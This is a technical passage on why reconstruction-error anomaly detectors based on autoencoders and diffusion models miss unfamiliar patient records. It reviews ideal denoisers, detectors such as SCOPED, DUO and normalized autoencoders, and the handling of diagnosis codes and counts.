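When σ is small, the ideal denoiser misses only records in a narrow strip around the midpoint between the two centres. With σ = 0.1 and a threshold that flags 5% of familiar patients, it misses records within 0.03 of the midpoint, a strip that covers 1% of the distance between the centres. With σ = 1, it misses records within 0.17.

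Adding noise to the record before denoising mostly solves the problem. The noise pushes a record at 0 to one side, and the denoiser then moves it further towards the group on that side, so the output ends up away from 0. The table compares the ideal denoiser with and without the added noise.

| Noise level σ | Clean input: average familiar patient | Clean input: midpoint | Noised input: average familiar patient | Noised input: midpoint |
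|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.26 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0 | 4.1 | 3.6 |

At σ = 1, the noised-input error at the midpoint is 18 times the average for familiar patients. At σ = 3, the midpoint has a lower error than the average patient under both recipes. That σ is half the distance between the groups, so a noisy record could often have come from either one. The denoiser then outputs a value closer to 0, which is accurate for the patient at 0 but wrong for nearly everyone else.

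Javid and colleagues proved a general version of this reversal for noised inputs. In their model, the familiar data lie on two thin parallel sheets and the OOD data lie on the plane halfway between them. The OOD data have the lower average error when the noise is large compared with the distance between the sheets, but the familiar data have the lower error when the noise is small enough. Numerical evaluation of their formula shows that the switch occurs when the sheets are about 2.1σ apart, so for thin groups 6 apart the ordering would flip at a σ of roughly 2.8.

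### Data that are easy to denoise

The ordering can also invert without any valley in the density. Let p be the distribution of familiar records and q the distribution of OOD records. Write V_p for the average variance of a clean familiar record given its noisy version, which is the error that no denoiser can remove, and V_q for the same quantity in the OOD data. Javid and colleagues showed that, for the best denoiser of familiar data and noised inputs,

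average OOD error − average familiar error = (V_q − V_p) + σ⁴ E‖∇log p_σ − ∇log q_σ‖²,

where the expectation runs over noisy OOD records.

The proof uses a second denoiser, the best one for the OOD data, as a reference. On an OOD record, the familiar denoiser's residual equals the reference denoiser's residual plus the difference between the two denoisers' outputs. Squaring this sum gives a cross term, which averages to zero because the reference denoiser outputs the mean of the possible clean records. The reference denoiser's residual contributes V_q. By Tweedie's formula, the two outputs differ by σ² times the difference between the two log-density gradients, and squaring this gives the σ⁴ term. The average error on the familiar data is V_p.

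The σ⁴ term measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. V_q − V_p compares how hard the two kinds of data are to denoise and can have either sign. If the OOD data are much easier to denoise, this difference outweighs the mismatch term, and OOD records have a lower average error than in-distribution records.

For example, an invented lab value has mean 0 in both groups, with standard deviation 1 among a hospital's patients and 0.5 among healthy volunteers. With σ = 1, V_p is 0.5 and V_q is 0.2, so the volunteers are easier to denoise by 0.3. The mismatch term adds only 0.11, which makes the volunteers' average error 0.31, compared with 0.50 for the patients. The low error does little harm here, because nearly every volunteer's value would be ordinary in a patient.

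The same inversion occurs with inputs that nobody would confuse. Javid and colleagues trained denoisers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs of animals and objects, and tested them on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. These two pairs showed the strongest inversion in their benchmark. Using a separate denoiser trained on SVHN, they estimated each term of the equation. The house numbers were easier to denoise than the CIFAR photographs, and the mismatch term offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. The two estimated terms added up to the observed gap within 8.3% at every noise level, and within 1.3% for σ up to 0.34, so the decomposition describes these networks well even though neither denoiser is ideal.

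A hospital that trains an autoencoder on a varied patient population risks treating a high reconstruction error as normal. Any sufficiently simple record would then fall below that level and go unflagged, even if the patient is unfamiliar. A record with most measurements missing may be one example.

### Curvature and sensitivity as extra signals

At the midpoint between the two groups the density is flat, but it rises in both directions, whereas at a peak it falls. A detector that also measures curvature can use this difference. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, divide the squared length of the gradient by the curvature:

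T(x) = ‖∇log p(x)‖² / κ(x),

where κ(x) is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p, one for each feature. By a standard identity, the numerator and denominator have the same average over familiar data, so T should usually be close to 1 for a familiar record. For Gaussian data with *d* independent features of equal variance, T averages exactly 1 with a standard deviation of √(2/d), which is 0.06 for 588 features.

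Raw values of T are not comparable between datasets or noise levels, so SCOPED first estimates how T is distributed among familiar inputs. Its anomaly score is high when a new input's T is improbable under that distribution, whether too large or too small.

Summing over features can hide a single unusual value. Suppose the two-group measurement is one of 588 features and the other 587 are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. At σ = 0.1, a patient who lies exactly between the groups and is ordinary in everything else has a T of about 1.06. That is only one standard deviation above the average, so SCOPED would not flag the patient.

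SCOPED's AUROC averaged 89.2% across nine pairs of image datasets, but it was 47.7%, slightly worse than chance, when CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 the unfamiliar one. All nine tests used the same diffusion model, trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, and used the familiar images only to calibrate T.

DUO, a detector by Javid and colleagues, uses the network's sensitivity to small changes in its input. They proved that in the two-sheet model, at every noise level, the variance of the clean record given the noisy one is larger on average for records on the midplane than for familiar records. This variance is proportional to the Jacobian of the best denoiser, so sensitivity still separates the two kinds of record at noise levels where the midplane records have the lower reconstruction error. The difference fades as the noise becomes very large.

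Sensitivity can't help with the volunteers, however. If familiar records form a single Gaussian cloud, the Jacobian of the best denoiser is the same for every input, so sensitivity adds nothing when the OOD data are simply less spread out. It helps when the data form several clusters.

DUO measures sensitivity inside the network instead of at its output. It slightly perturbs a noised image in 32 random directions, records how one intermediate layer responds, and sums the three strongest components of the response. It standardizes this sum and the reconstruction error on familiar images, then adds them. For house numbers, the shift in sensitivity at the output was close to zero or in the wrong direction, while intermediate layers responded clearly. The theory doesn't predict which layer will be informative, so DUO picks the one that best separates familiar images from rotated and flipped copies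 of them. Lab results can't be rotated or flipped, so a hospital would need another way to choose the layer.

The random nudges may also suit images better than patient records. A random nudge across 588 features has, on average, 1/588 of its squared length along any one feature, so 32 nudges could easily miss a single critical measurement. A hospital's network would probably be small enough to nudge every feature in turn.

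Across 12 pairs of image datasets, DUO averaged 89.7%, compared with 83.8% for EigenScore, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. DUO scored 98.6% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, one of the two inverted pairs, and 83.9% for CIFAR-100 against house numbers, but only 54.4% for CIFAR-100 against celebrity faces.

### Combining several noise levels

The noised-input error does not reveal the midpoint record at σ = 3 but clearly reveals it at σ = 1, which suggests measuring the error at several noise levels. In theory, the errors at all levels together are enough to recover differences in log-density. By the result of Kong and colleagues, half the integral of the noised-input error over 1/σ² is 17.3 higher at the midpoint than at the centre of either group, which is exactly the difference in log-density.

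Real detectors combine errors from a handful of noise levels, and the result depends on how they combine them. As the noise grows without limit, the best denoiser returns the average of the training data for every input, so the error becomes the squared distance from the average patient. In the two-group example, the average patient is the midpoint, so the midpoint has no error, while familiar patients have an average error of 9.25. A plain average over noise levels would give these high-noise errors the most weight, because they are hundreds of times larger than the errors at σ = 0.1. DUO avoids this by standardizing the error at each level using familiar data. SCOPED computes a calibrated anomaly score at two levels and takes the larger.

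Adding a second level raised SCOPED's average AUROC only from 88.4% to 89.2%. Choosing the single best level for each pair with hindsight gave 94.4%, so the choice of level matters more than the number of levels, but a hospital can't know the best level in advance. MSMA, an older detector that uses the length of the gradient at ten levels, averaged 92.8% in the same comparison.

The results of such comparisons can depend as much on the details of the set-up as on the choice of detector. For example, DDPM-OOD is a detector that denoises each image from many noise levels and measures the errors. Its AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers is 94.4% in the results of Javid and colleagues, but 39.0%, which is worse than chance, in those of Barkley and colleagues, who copied the figure from an earlier benchmark.

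### Distant records that a network copies

The failures described so far occur in an ideal denoiser. Trained autoencoders have others, the simplest of which have been proven. Building on 1988 work by Bourlard and Kamp, Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that a linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs some records arbitrarily far from all the training data.

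They start with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the *d* directions in which the training records vary most. Let V be the matrix whose *d* columns are these directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The reconstruction of a centred record *a*, written as a row, is aVVᵀ. Now choose any *d* numbers, put them in a row *c*, and construct the record a = cVᵀ. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix,

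aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

and the error is zero. Nothing limits the size of *c*. To get away from all the training records at once, start at the outer edge of the training data's projection onto these directions and move outwards. The distance to every training record eventually exceeds any chosen value, and the error stays at zero.

A linear autoencoder that has reached its minimum loss uses the same *d* directions. Its encoder may mix them in any invertible way, but its decoder undoes the mixing, so the product of the two is again VVᵀ and the proof still applies. The network that copied blood pressures of 600, 450 and 500 is an example.

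Unusual records that are reconstructed well make up a small fraction of all possible records. With 15 middle units and 588 features, a deviation in a random direction has on average only 2.6% of its squared length in the directions the network copies, and the rest shows up as error. But unusual patients do not deviate at random. The network copies the directions in which familiar patients differ most, so a patient with a common illness of unprecedented severity could deviate mostly along them.

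A simple range check on each feature catches the extreme cases, because a record far enough from every training patient must have at least one feature outside the range of the training data. The check works less well if charting errors in the training data have widened the ranges, and it can't catch an unusual combination of ordinary values.

### ReLU and sigmoid networks

Networks with ReLU units can behave like linear ones outside the training data, because a single linear formula applies far enough out. Bouman and Heskes give a minimal example in which every normal record has two features with equal values. An autoencoder with one ReLU unit in the middle learns to copy these records and will also copy (*c*, *c*) for any *c* larger than those in the training data.

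They then trained small ReLU networks, each with a single middle unit, on two-dimensional data. With one Gaussian cloud, the network had a region of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data, where the error was lower than in much of the region containing the data. The encoder and decoder did not match perfectly, so the copying did not extend to infinity as it does in the linear proof. A curved, banana-shaped cloud produced even larger regions of near-perfect reconstruction. With two separate clouds, a patch of low error appeared between them. This resembles the midpoint problem but has a different cause. Bouman and Heskes suspect that the units responsible for the patch had barely changed from their random starting values.

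Sigmoid units level off for large inputs, so a sigmoid network has trouble reconstructing a record far from the data. On the single cloud, the region of low error ended about where the data ended. On two clouds, the sigmoids used for each cloud overlapped, and together they produced a band of low error between the clouds. A large area of the band had a lower error than many normal records, though no point in it had a lower error than all of them. Sigmoids are also harder to train in deep networks, because the training signal weakens as it passes back through the layers.

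### An image that resembles no digit

Bouman and Heskes next trained a convolutional autoencoder with two middle units on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 from the MNIST image collection. The small middle layer mattered because some researchers had blamed this kind of failure on networks with enough capacity to copy anything. They went through a grid of values for the two units, decoded each point into an image, and measured how well the network reconstructed that image. One image, from a point outside the region the training digits occupied, had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47, about 600 times as much. The image shared strokes with the training digits but looked like none of them.

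In a second network, trained on 0 and 1, the search found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022. The lowest error on any training digit was 1.61.

These ratios exaggerate how often the problem would arise in use. Bouman and Heskes searched for images that the network could copy, using its own decoder to build the candidates. With only two middle units, the network also reconstructed ordinary digits badly, which raised the error used for comparison. One region of low error at the edge of the 1s contained slanted 1s, which are normal. The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A developer with only normal data can't tell from the reconstruction errors whether the network has such a region.

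Real inputs do fall into these regions. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained autoencoders on nine of the ten digits and treated the tenth as OOD. When they left out the 1s, the AUROC was 13.1% for a plain autoencoder and 12.4% for a denoising one, so a 1 had a *lower* error than a digit the network had seen about 87% of the time. Yoon and colleagues think the network can assemble missing digits from the strokes of the others. A 4 overlapping a 7, for example, looks much like a 9.

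### Distance in the middle layer

A distant record that the network copies is usually also distant in the middle layer. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, therefore add a second term to the reconstruction error. If *z* is the vector of middle-layer values for a record, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of those values over the training data, the *Mahalanobis distance* is

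D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations the record is from the average, accounting for correlations. The anomaly score adds this distance to the reconstruction error, after dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out familiar data.

In the two-lab example with a one-unit bottleneck, the patient at (10, 10) has no reconstruction error but is 10 standard deviations from the average in the bottleneck. The discordant patient at (1.5, −1.5) is exactly average in the bottleneck and stands out only in the reconstruction error, so the sum of the two measures detects both patients.

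Denouden and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each MNIST digit and treated the other nine digits as out-of-distribution. They compared reconstruction error alone with the sum of reconstruction error and the Mahalanobis distance in the middle layer, using the middle-layer size where reconstruction error alone worked best. The sum had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits. It raised the AUROC from 86.1% to 91.2% for 3s and from 77.8% to 83.6% for 8s, but lowered it from 92.0% to 80.2% for 5s. Adding the distance could also lower the AUROC when the middle layer was very wide. For 0s, it raised the AUROC from 97.9% to 99.5% with 16 middle units but lowered it from 84.8% to 77.3% with 512.

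Mahalanobis distance from a single mean can miss unusual records when familiar patients form several groups. For the groups centred at −3 and 3, the overall mean is 0, so a record at the midpoint has a distance of zero. Denouden and colleagues tested only one class of familiar data at a time and left tests with several classes to future work.

Measuring the distance to the nearest training patient in the autoencoder's middle layer can detect unusual records that are reconstructed well. Denouden and colleagues rejected such a method because it searches the whole training set for each input, but searching some 20,000 intensive-care stays is quick. The argument for the method is that a record with a low error is close to the decoder's output for its middle-layer values. If those values nearly match those of a training patient whose error is also low, and the decoder changes smoothly, the two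 records must be close.

Bouman and Heskes doubt that distances in the middle layer are reliable, and their network for 0s and 1s shows how relying on them can fail. The blended image lay where the two classes meet, but the training digits near it had high reconstruction errors, so its closeness to them was weak evidence about the image.

### Training against outliers that the network copies

Ordinary training never penalizes an autoencoder for copying something that is absent from the training data. Yoon and colleagues add such a penalty by turning the reconstruction error into a probability model, the *normalized autoencoder*:

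p_θ(x) = exp(−e(x)/T) / Ω.

T is the temperature, a positive constant, and Ω is the normalizing constant. The network is trained to maximize the probability of the training data. If it reconstructs an outlier well, the outlier takes up probability that would otherwise go to the training records, so the fit gets worse.

Since Ω is too hard to compute directly, each training step lowers the error on some training records and raises it on records sampled from the model. The sampler is a random walk that drifts towards low error. An outlier that the network reconstructs well has low error, so a good sampler will find it, and the next training step will raise its error.

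In a fully trained normalized autoencoder, unlike a denoising one, the error equals −T times the log-density, plus a constant. The midpoint between the two groups would therefore have an error 17.3T higher than the centre of either group.

Yoon and colleagues compared the AUROCs of three autoencoders with the same architecture.

| Familiar data and OOD data | Plain | Denoising | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
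| Nine digits; held-out 1 | 13.1% | 12.4% | 91.9% |
| Nine digits; held-out 9 | 53.7% | 62.5% | 93.4% |
| Average over all ten held-out digits | 67.7% | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10; house numbers | 17.5% | 17.5% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10; plain gray images | 0.6% | 0.1% | 96.3% |

Denoising helped with some digits but not with house numbers or gray images, which are easy to denoise. The normalized autoencoder improved on both in every row of the table.

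The gain depends on the sampler. Common methods start the random walk at a training record or at random noise. Their average scores over held-out digits were 67.9% and 68.2%, about the same as for a plain autoencoder. A short walk from a training record never reaches a distant outlier. Yoon and colleagues instead start at images produced by the decoder, because anything the network copies well must be close to one of its outputs.

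This makes training slower and harder to get right. Every step needs new samples, and on larger image datasets the method worked well only after the network had first been trained in the ordinary way. Yoon and colleagues also chose their settings using an OOD dataset that was not part of the final test. A hospital would need examples of unfamiliar patients to do the same. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) develops the idea further, with the same aim of making the error rise as the density of the training data falls.

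Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* that an autoencoder trained on several groups may learn to reproduce every combination of the groups' features, including combinations that no group has. The opposite failure happens when the middle layer is too small. The network then keeps only what the groups share, so familiar patients get high errors.

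To stop autoencoders from reconstructing unusual inputs well, Yamaç and colleagues give the network a perturbed copy of each training record. One term of the loss pulls the output towards the original, as in denoising, and another pushes it away from the perturbed copy until the distance between them is at least a set fraction of the perturbation's size. They report better detection on standard benchmarks, but their guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the perturbations reach. A denoising autoencoder trained with small noise has the same limitation.

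### Searching for blind spots before deployment

Before using an autoencoder, Bouman and Heskes advise developers to search for records that are far from the training data but still reconstructed well. A grid search is enough for an autoencoder with two middle units. The intensive-care autoencoder has 15, so a grid of ten values per unit would have 10¹⁵ points, and they suggest an optimization method instead. The method would start from a decoded record and change it step by step to lower the reconstruction error, while keeping the record at a minimum distance from the training data.

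For a linear or ReLU network, a search for unusual inputs with low reconstruction error will often succeed. The result matters most if a real patient could have the record it finds. A clinician would dismiss a blood pressure of 600, and a range check would reject it. A record halfway between two groups of patients, with every value in its normal range, deserves more attention. The developer could add the distance to the nearest training patient as a second test, or retrain the network to give that record a high error.

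A search that finds no blind spots is weaker evidence than one that finds some, because it may have started in the wrong places. Its result also applies only to the network searched. Blind spots can vanish and return from one pass through the training data to the next, so the developer would have to repeat the search on the final weights every time the hospital retrains the autoencoder.

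## Denoising diagnosis codes, counts and other non-continuous data

Many entries in a patient record cannot change by a small amount. A diagnosis code is present or absent, an admission type is one of a few categories, and the number of heart-rate readings is a whole number. Even the 588 intensive-care features of Ulmer and colleagues include 98 counts of readings. For such entries, a denoising autoencoder estimates how much more likely the record would be if one entry were different, rather than the log-density gradient.

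### Ratios in place of gradients

Because discrete data have no log-density gradient, Meng, Ermon and colleagues (2022), in *Concrete Score Matching*, replace it with comparisons between neighbouring records. For a record x and a neighbour x′ that differs from it in one entry, they compute

(p(x′) − p(x)) / p(x),

the relative change in probability on moving from one to the other. If the data are continuous and the neighbours lie a distance δ away along each feature, this quantity divided by δ becomes the log-density gradient as δ shrinks.

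The ratios p(x′)/p(x) also determine the whole distribution, provided that chains of neighbours connect all the records that can occur. Multiplying the ratios along a chain gives the ratio between its two ends, and the probabilities are then fixed because they must add up to one. The normalizing constant cancels in these ratios, as it does in the gradient. Hyvärinen used this cancellation in 2007 to fit models of binary data. *Discrete Action Matching* (2026) describes the method as the discrete counterpart of fitting the gradient, and *Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching* (2012) extends it to variables with more than two values.

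### The binary case

Suppose the developer flips each code in a training record with a small probability ε and trains the network to output the original. Write x̃ for the noisy record and x̃ʲ for the same record with code j flipped. Either the noise left code j alone, which has probability 1 − ε, or it flipped the code, which has probability ε. If ε is small enough to ignore flips elsewhere in the record, the original was x̃ in one case and x̃ʲ in the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the noise flipped code j are

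ε/(1 − ε) · p(x̃ʲ)/p(x̃).

When these odds are low, the probability that code j was flipped is approximately ε · p(x̃ʲ)/p(x̃), where the ratio compares the probabilities of neighbouring records. The output that minimises squared error for a code is the probability that its original value was 1. The residual for code j is therefore as large as the flip probability and points towards the other value.

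If a record lists insulin but no diabetes code, and the same record with the code is 49 times as likely, then with ε = 0.01 the odds that noise removed the code are 0.0101 × 49 = 0.495. The denoiser therefore outputs 0.33 for the code, which adds 0.33² = 0.11 to the squared error. (The approximation gives 0.49, which is too high because the odds are not low.) If the record lists both insulin and diabetes, the ratio is 1/49, the flip probability is 0.0002, and the code adds almost nothing to the error.

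The formula also has an exact version, which allows for flips in the other codes. Let r be the ratio p_ε(x̃ʲ)/p_ε(x̃), where p_ε is the distribution of noisy records. Then

P(code j flipped | x̃) = ε[(1 − ε)r − ε] / (1 − 2ε).

In the example, r is 32.8 and the result is again 0.33. This is the binary counterpart of Tweedie's formula. *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (Lou, Meng and Ermon, 2023) proves a general version for any discrete noise of this step-by-step kind. Its networks learn only the ratios between records that differ in one entry. Those ratios are enough to judge one code at a time, but recovering the probability of an entire clean record requires ratios between records that differ in many entries.

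Between two groups of patients, the Gaussian denoiser's reconstruction error can vanish, but the binary denoiser's does not. Suppose two codes nearly always occur together, so that 49% of patients have both, 49% have neither, 1% have only the first and 1% have only the second. A record with only one of the codes lies between the groups, and both of its neighbours are 49 times likelier. With ε = 0.01, the denoiser gives each code a flip probability of 0.25, for a total squared error of 0.12. The pulls towards the two groups affect separate entries of the residual, so they cannot cancel as they can in the single entry of a continuous feature.

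Reconstruction error still misses records that are rare but consistent. If a patient has a one-in-a-million disease and all the codes that usually go with it, removing any one of those codes makes the record even rarer. Every neighbour ratio is small, so the ideal denoiser returns the record almost unchanged.

### Categories and counts

Each value of a category with K possible values has K − 1 neighbours, and the denoiser outputs a probability for each possible value. Robbins found the corresponding formula for counts in 1956. If the developer replaces each count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the true count, the best denoiser turns a noisy count n into (n + 1) · P(n + 1)/P(n), where P is the distribution of the noisy counts. For example, if every familiar patient had 15 heart-rate readings, noisy counts of 5 would be three times as common as noisy counts of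 4, and the denoiser would turn a 4 into 5 × 3 = 15.

Many developers treat codes and counts as ordinary numbers. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, warn that many density estimators do not suit discrete data. One workaround converts whole numbers into continuous values, but it makes no sense for categories without a natural order. They advise hospitals to consider the share of categorical features when choosing a detector.

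### Gaussian noise on codes and the kurtosis rule

The kurtosis-guided detector of Livernoche and colleagues adds Gaussian noise to every feature, whatever its type. It sets the noise level of feature j to

σⱼ = 0.5 · (1 + 0.33(κⱼ − 3)),

limited to between 0.1 and 2.0, where κⱼ is the feature's kurtosis. Livernoche and colleagues derive the form of this rule from a coverage requirement. They look for the smallest noise that carries a typical record into the tail of the feature with a chosen probability. That noise is proportional to how far the tail extends, and for symmetric distributions with one peak the extent grows roughly in line with κ − 3. Because skew or a second peak would distort the kurtosis, they first rearrange each feature's histogram, placing the tallest bar in the middle and the others around it in decreasing order.

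A yes-or-no code takes only two values, so its distribution has no tail. If a share q of patients have the code, the two values are D = 1/√(q(1 − q)) apart after standardization. In the insulin example, Gaussian noise multiplies the odds of 49 by exp(−D²/2σ²), the relative chance that the noise moved the value from one to the other. The table applies the kurtosis rule to a missing code at three levels of prevalence, assuming that the rest of the record is known exactly.

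| Share of patients with the code | Kurtosis | Noise level σ | Distance between the two values | Ideal denoiser's output for the missing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 0.000001 |
| 7% | 12.4 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 98 | 2.0 | 10.1 | 0.0002 |

The evidence that the code is missing is equally strong in all three rows, but the denoiser detects only the missing code with 7% prevalence. For the other two, the noise is too small relative to the gap between the code's two values, so the denoiser keeps the value it is given. A trained network may behave differently from this ideal denoiser, because it has hardly any training examples between the two values.

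The detector's average AUC-PR was 0.627, against 0.594 for the best competing method, but this is weak evidence of how well it would handle records full of codes. Twelve of the 57 benchmark datasets are medical, and the widest of those has 33 features. Livernoche and colleagues also tried slopes from 0.012 to 0.875 in place of 0.33, and the average result changed little. With a slope of 0.012, most features get nearly the same noise level, so it is unclear how much of the gain over a single level comes from the kurtosis rule. They report that the advantage disappears on image features that are already close to Gaussian.

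### Masking noise in *Deep Patient*

An older approach to codes deletes entries instead of blurring them. Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Patient*, trained denoising autoencoders on the records of about 700,000 patients in New York's Mount Sinai health system. Each record was a list of 41,072 entries, mostly counts of how often a diagnosis, drug, procedure or lab test appeared, plus a summary of the clinical notes as 300 topics. Only about 1% were nonzero. They scaled every entry to between 0 and 1, set a random fraction of the entries to zero, and trained the network to restore the original values. They compared the deletions to diagnoses or medications that nobody had recorded.

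The loss was the cross-entropy between the original entries x and the outputs z:

−Σⱼ [xⱼ log zⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) log(1 − zⱼ)].

For a yes-or-no code, cross-entropy and squared error are both minimized by outputting the probability that the code was present. They differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors. If the network assigns a 99% probability to a code that is absent, the squared error is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6. Squared error for a code cannot exceed 1, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.

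A hospital that uses cross-entropy as an anomaly score for scaled counts needs to subtract the minimum possible cross-entropy for each count. When the network reproduces a count exactly, the cross-entropy is zero if the scaled count is 0 or 1, but 0.69 if it is 0.5. Without this correction, patients with mid-range counts will look unusual.

Writing zeros is also a one-way corruption, since it can remove a code but never add one. If the developer deletes each entry with probability ν, the odds that an absent code was originally present are ν times the neighbour ratio. In the insulin example, ν = 0.01 again gives a probability of 0.33. A code that is present cannot have been added by the corruption, so the ideal denoiser always reconstructs it as present. A diagnosis entered by mistake raises the error only indirectly, if it makes other codes appear to be missing.

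Miotto and colleagues stacked three autoencoders, took the 500 values in the middle layer of the last one as a summary of each patient, and trained random forests on these summaries to predict which of 78 diseases a patient would develop within a year. On 76,214 test patients, the average AUROC was 77.3%, compared with 65.9% for the raw entries and 69.6% for principal component analysis. The AUROC stayed below 60% for hypertension and uncomplicated diabetes, partly because the records counted lab tests but left out their results. The experiment shows that a network trained with masking noise can learn useful regularities among codes, but Miotto and colleagues did not use the reconstruction error as a warning or test whether the network can recognize an unfamiliar patient.

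Later encoders of health records used the same approach for the same purpose. *Representation learning for clinical time series prediction tasks in electronic health records* (2019) uses a recurrent denoising autoencoder, which reads a record as a sequence over time, to predict death and accompanying diseases in heart-failure patients. *Multimodal deep learning models for early detection of Alzheimer's disease stage* (2021) applies zero-masking to health records and genetic data.

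### Masks in models of mixed tables

Newer models mark a hidden entry with a special symbol, so the network can tell a hidden code from an absent one. The best prediction for a hidden code is its probability given the visible entries. In the insulin example, that probability is 49/50 for the diabetes code and does not depend on ε.

Most of these models generate synthetic tables. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes three of them. TabDDPM adds Gaussian noise to numbers and randomly switches categories, TabSyn converts each row into continuous values before adding noise, and TabDiff adds Gaussian noise to numbers and masks categories, with a learned noise schedule for each feature. *CDMD* (2026) trains one such model on many different tables at once. Such a model could in principle detect unfamiliar patients, because its denoising loss on a record is an upper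 bound on the record's negative log-probability.

*Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Liang and Xie, 2026) presents a detector built directly on masking. Its network is trained only on normal records. To score a new record, the detector hides a random 10% of the entries, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, with 16 random choices at each level. The anomaly score is the average *surprisal* of the hidden entries, meaning minus the log of the probability that the network gave to the true value. With all other entries visible, the missing diabetes code has a surprisal of 3.9, compared with 0.02 for a diabetes code that is present.

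On 14 tables, the detector had the best average rank of 14 methods, at 3.9. A version that estimates the probabilities from similar training records instead of using a network came second at 4.9, and the best existing method had 5.3. The ranking is encouraging for records made up mostly of codes, but 13 of the tables contain only discrete data, and the method sorts the continuous values in the other table into bins. Binning discards detail from continuous measurements, which make up most of the data in intensive-care records.

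Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method on records of 40 invented codes. Each code copies the same hidden coin flip, with an 8% chance of error, but in anomalous records one code copies the opposite of the flip. When the other codes are visible, the average surprisal of the altered code rises from 0.28 to 2.33. The illustration shows only that code, but the detector averages over all hidden codes. Averaged over all 40, surprisal rises only from 0.28 to 0.33, a rise of about half the standard deviation among normal records.

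### How averaging dilutes a single error

The same dilution affects any autoencoder that averages its error over features. If the reconstruction of one of 588 standardized features is off by three standard deviations, its squared error of 9 adds 9/588 = 0.015 to the mean. If a familiar patient's residuals are independent and Gaussian with a mean square of 0.3, the mean error varies between patients by chance with a standard deviation of 0.017, so one badly wrong feature is hard to see.

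Using the largest squared error instead of the mean reverses the problem. The table compares two invented patients, with both thresholds set to flag 5% of familiar patients.

| Patient | Chance of a flag from the mean error | Chance of a flag from the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| One feature with a squared error of 9, the rest ordinary | 20% | nearly 100% |
| Every residual's mean square 20% above normal | 93% | 18% |

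The largest error is better for detecting charting mistakes and single contradictory codes, while the mean is better for detecting a new population that differs slightly on every variable. Software can compute both, but two thresholds produce more false alarms than one unless the developer makes each stricter.

Real features are not independent. In the intensive-care data, each of the 14 measurements contributes 42 of the 588 features, so a faulty thermometer affects many features at once, while a wrong diagnosis code affects only its own entry. A reasonable compromise for these data would be to sum the error within each measurement and take the largest of the 14 sums.

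Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated Ulmer and colleagues' scaling test on 100 randomly chosen features, multiplying one at a time by 10, 100 or 1,000. The plain autoencoder's AUROC was 80.5%, 88.4% and 90.0% on eICU, and 76.4%, 83.9% and 86.6% on MIMIC-IV. Dilution probably explains part of the weakness at a factor of 10, because a feature that starts close to zero remains small. It can't easily explain why the AUROC stays below 100% at a factor of 1,000. A likely reason is that multiplying zero changes nothing.

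### Heavy tails, rare codes and remedies

A few features can also dominate the mean error. Many lab values are heavily skewed, with most patients in a narrow range and a few far above it. For a lab value whose logarithm is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the most extreme 1% of patients account for about half of the total squared deviation from the average, compared with 8% for a Gaussian lab value. A familiar patient at the 99.9th percentile of the skewed lab is 9.4 standard deviations above average. If the network fails to reproduce that value, the lab can add 0.15 to the mean error, ten times as much as the feature in the dilution example.

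Taking logarithms solves this for skewed lab values, because the same patient is then only 3.1 standard deviations above average. Replacing each value with its rank among the training patients has a similar effect, but it gives every value above the training maximum the same top rank. The most extreme unfamiliar patients would then look like the most extreme familiar ones.

Standardization makes the problem with rare codes worse. When only one patient in 10,000 has a code, its standardized value in that patient is about 100. If the autoencoder ignores the code, this single entry adds 17 to the mean error, which guarantees that the patient is flagged.

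A common remedy is to divide each feature's squared error by its average among held-out familiar patients. Deviations then count for more in features that the network usually reproduces closely, such as a mean arterial pressure that follows from the other two pressures. The division doesn't help with the rare code, because its average squared error is about 0.0001 and the patient's normalized error is again about 10,000. Surprisal handles such codes better, because minus the log of 0.0001 is 9.2, which is notable but does not overwhelm everything else. The two measures also combine naturally, because half the normalized squared error of a Gaussian feature equals its surprisal, up to a constant.

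The balance between feature types still depends on how the software combines their errors. The version of TabDiff in *AugMask* (2026), a method for training on incomplete tables, averages the squared errors of the numbers and the surprisals of the categories separately, then adds the two averages. In a record with 500 lab features and 10 codes, each code therefore has 50 times the weight of each lab. A variational autoencoder designed for mixed data did much worse than a plain autoencoder on most of the hospital tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, so handling types separately does not guarantee good detection.

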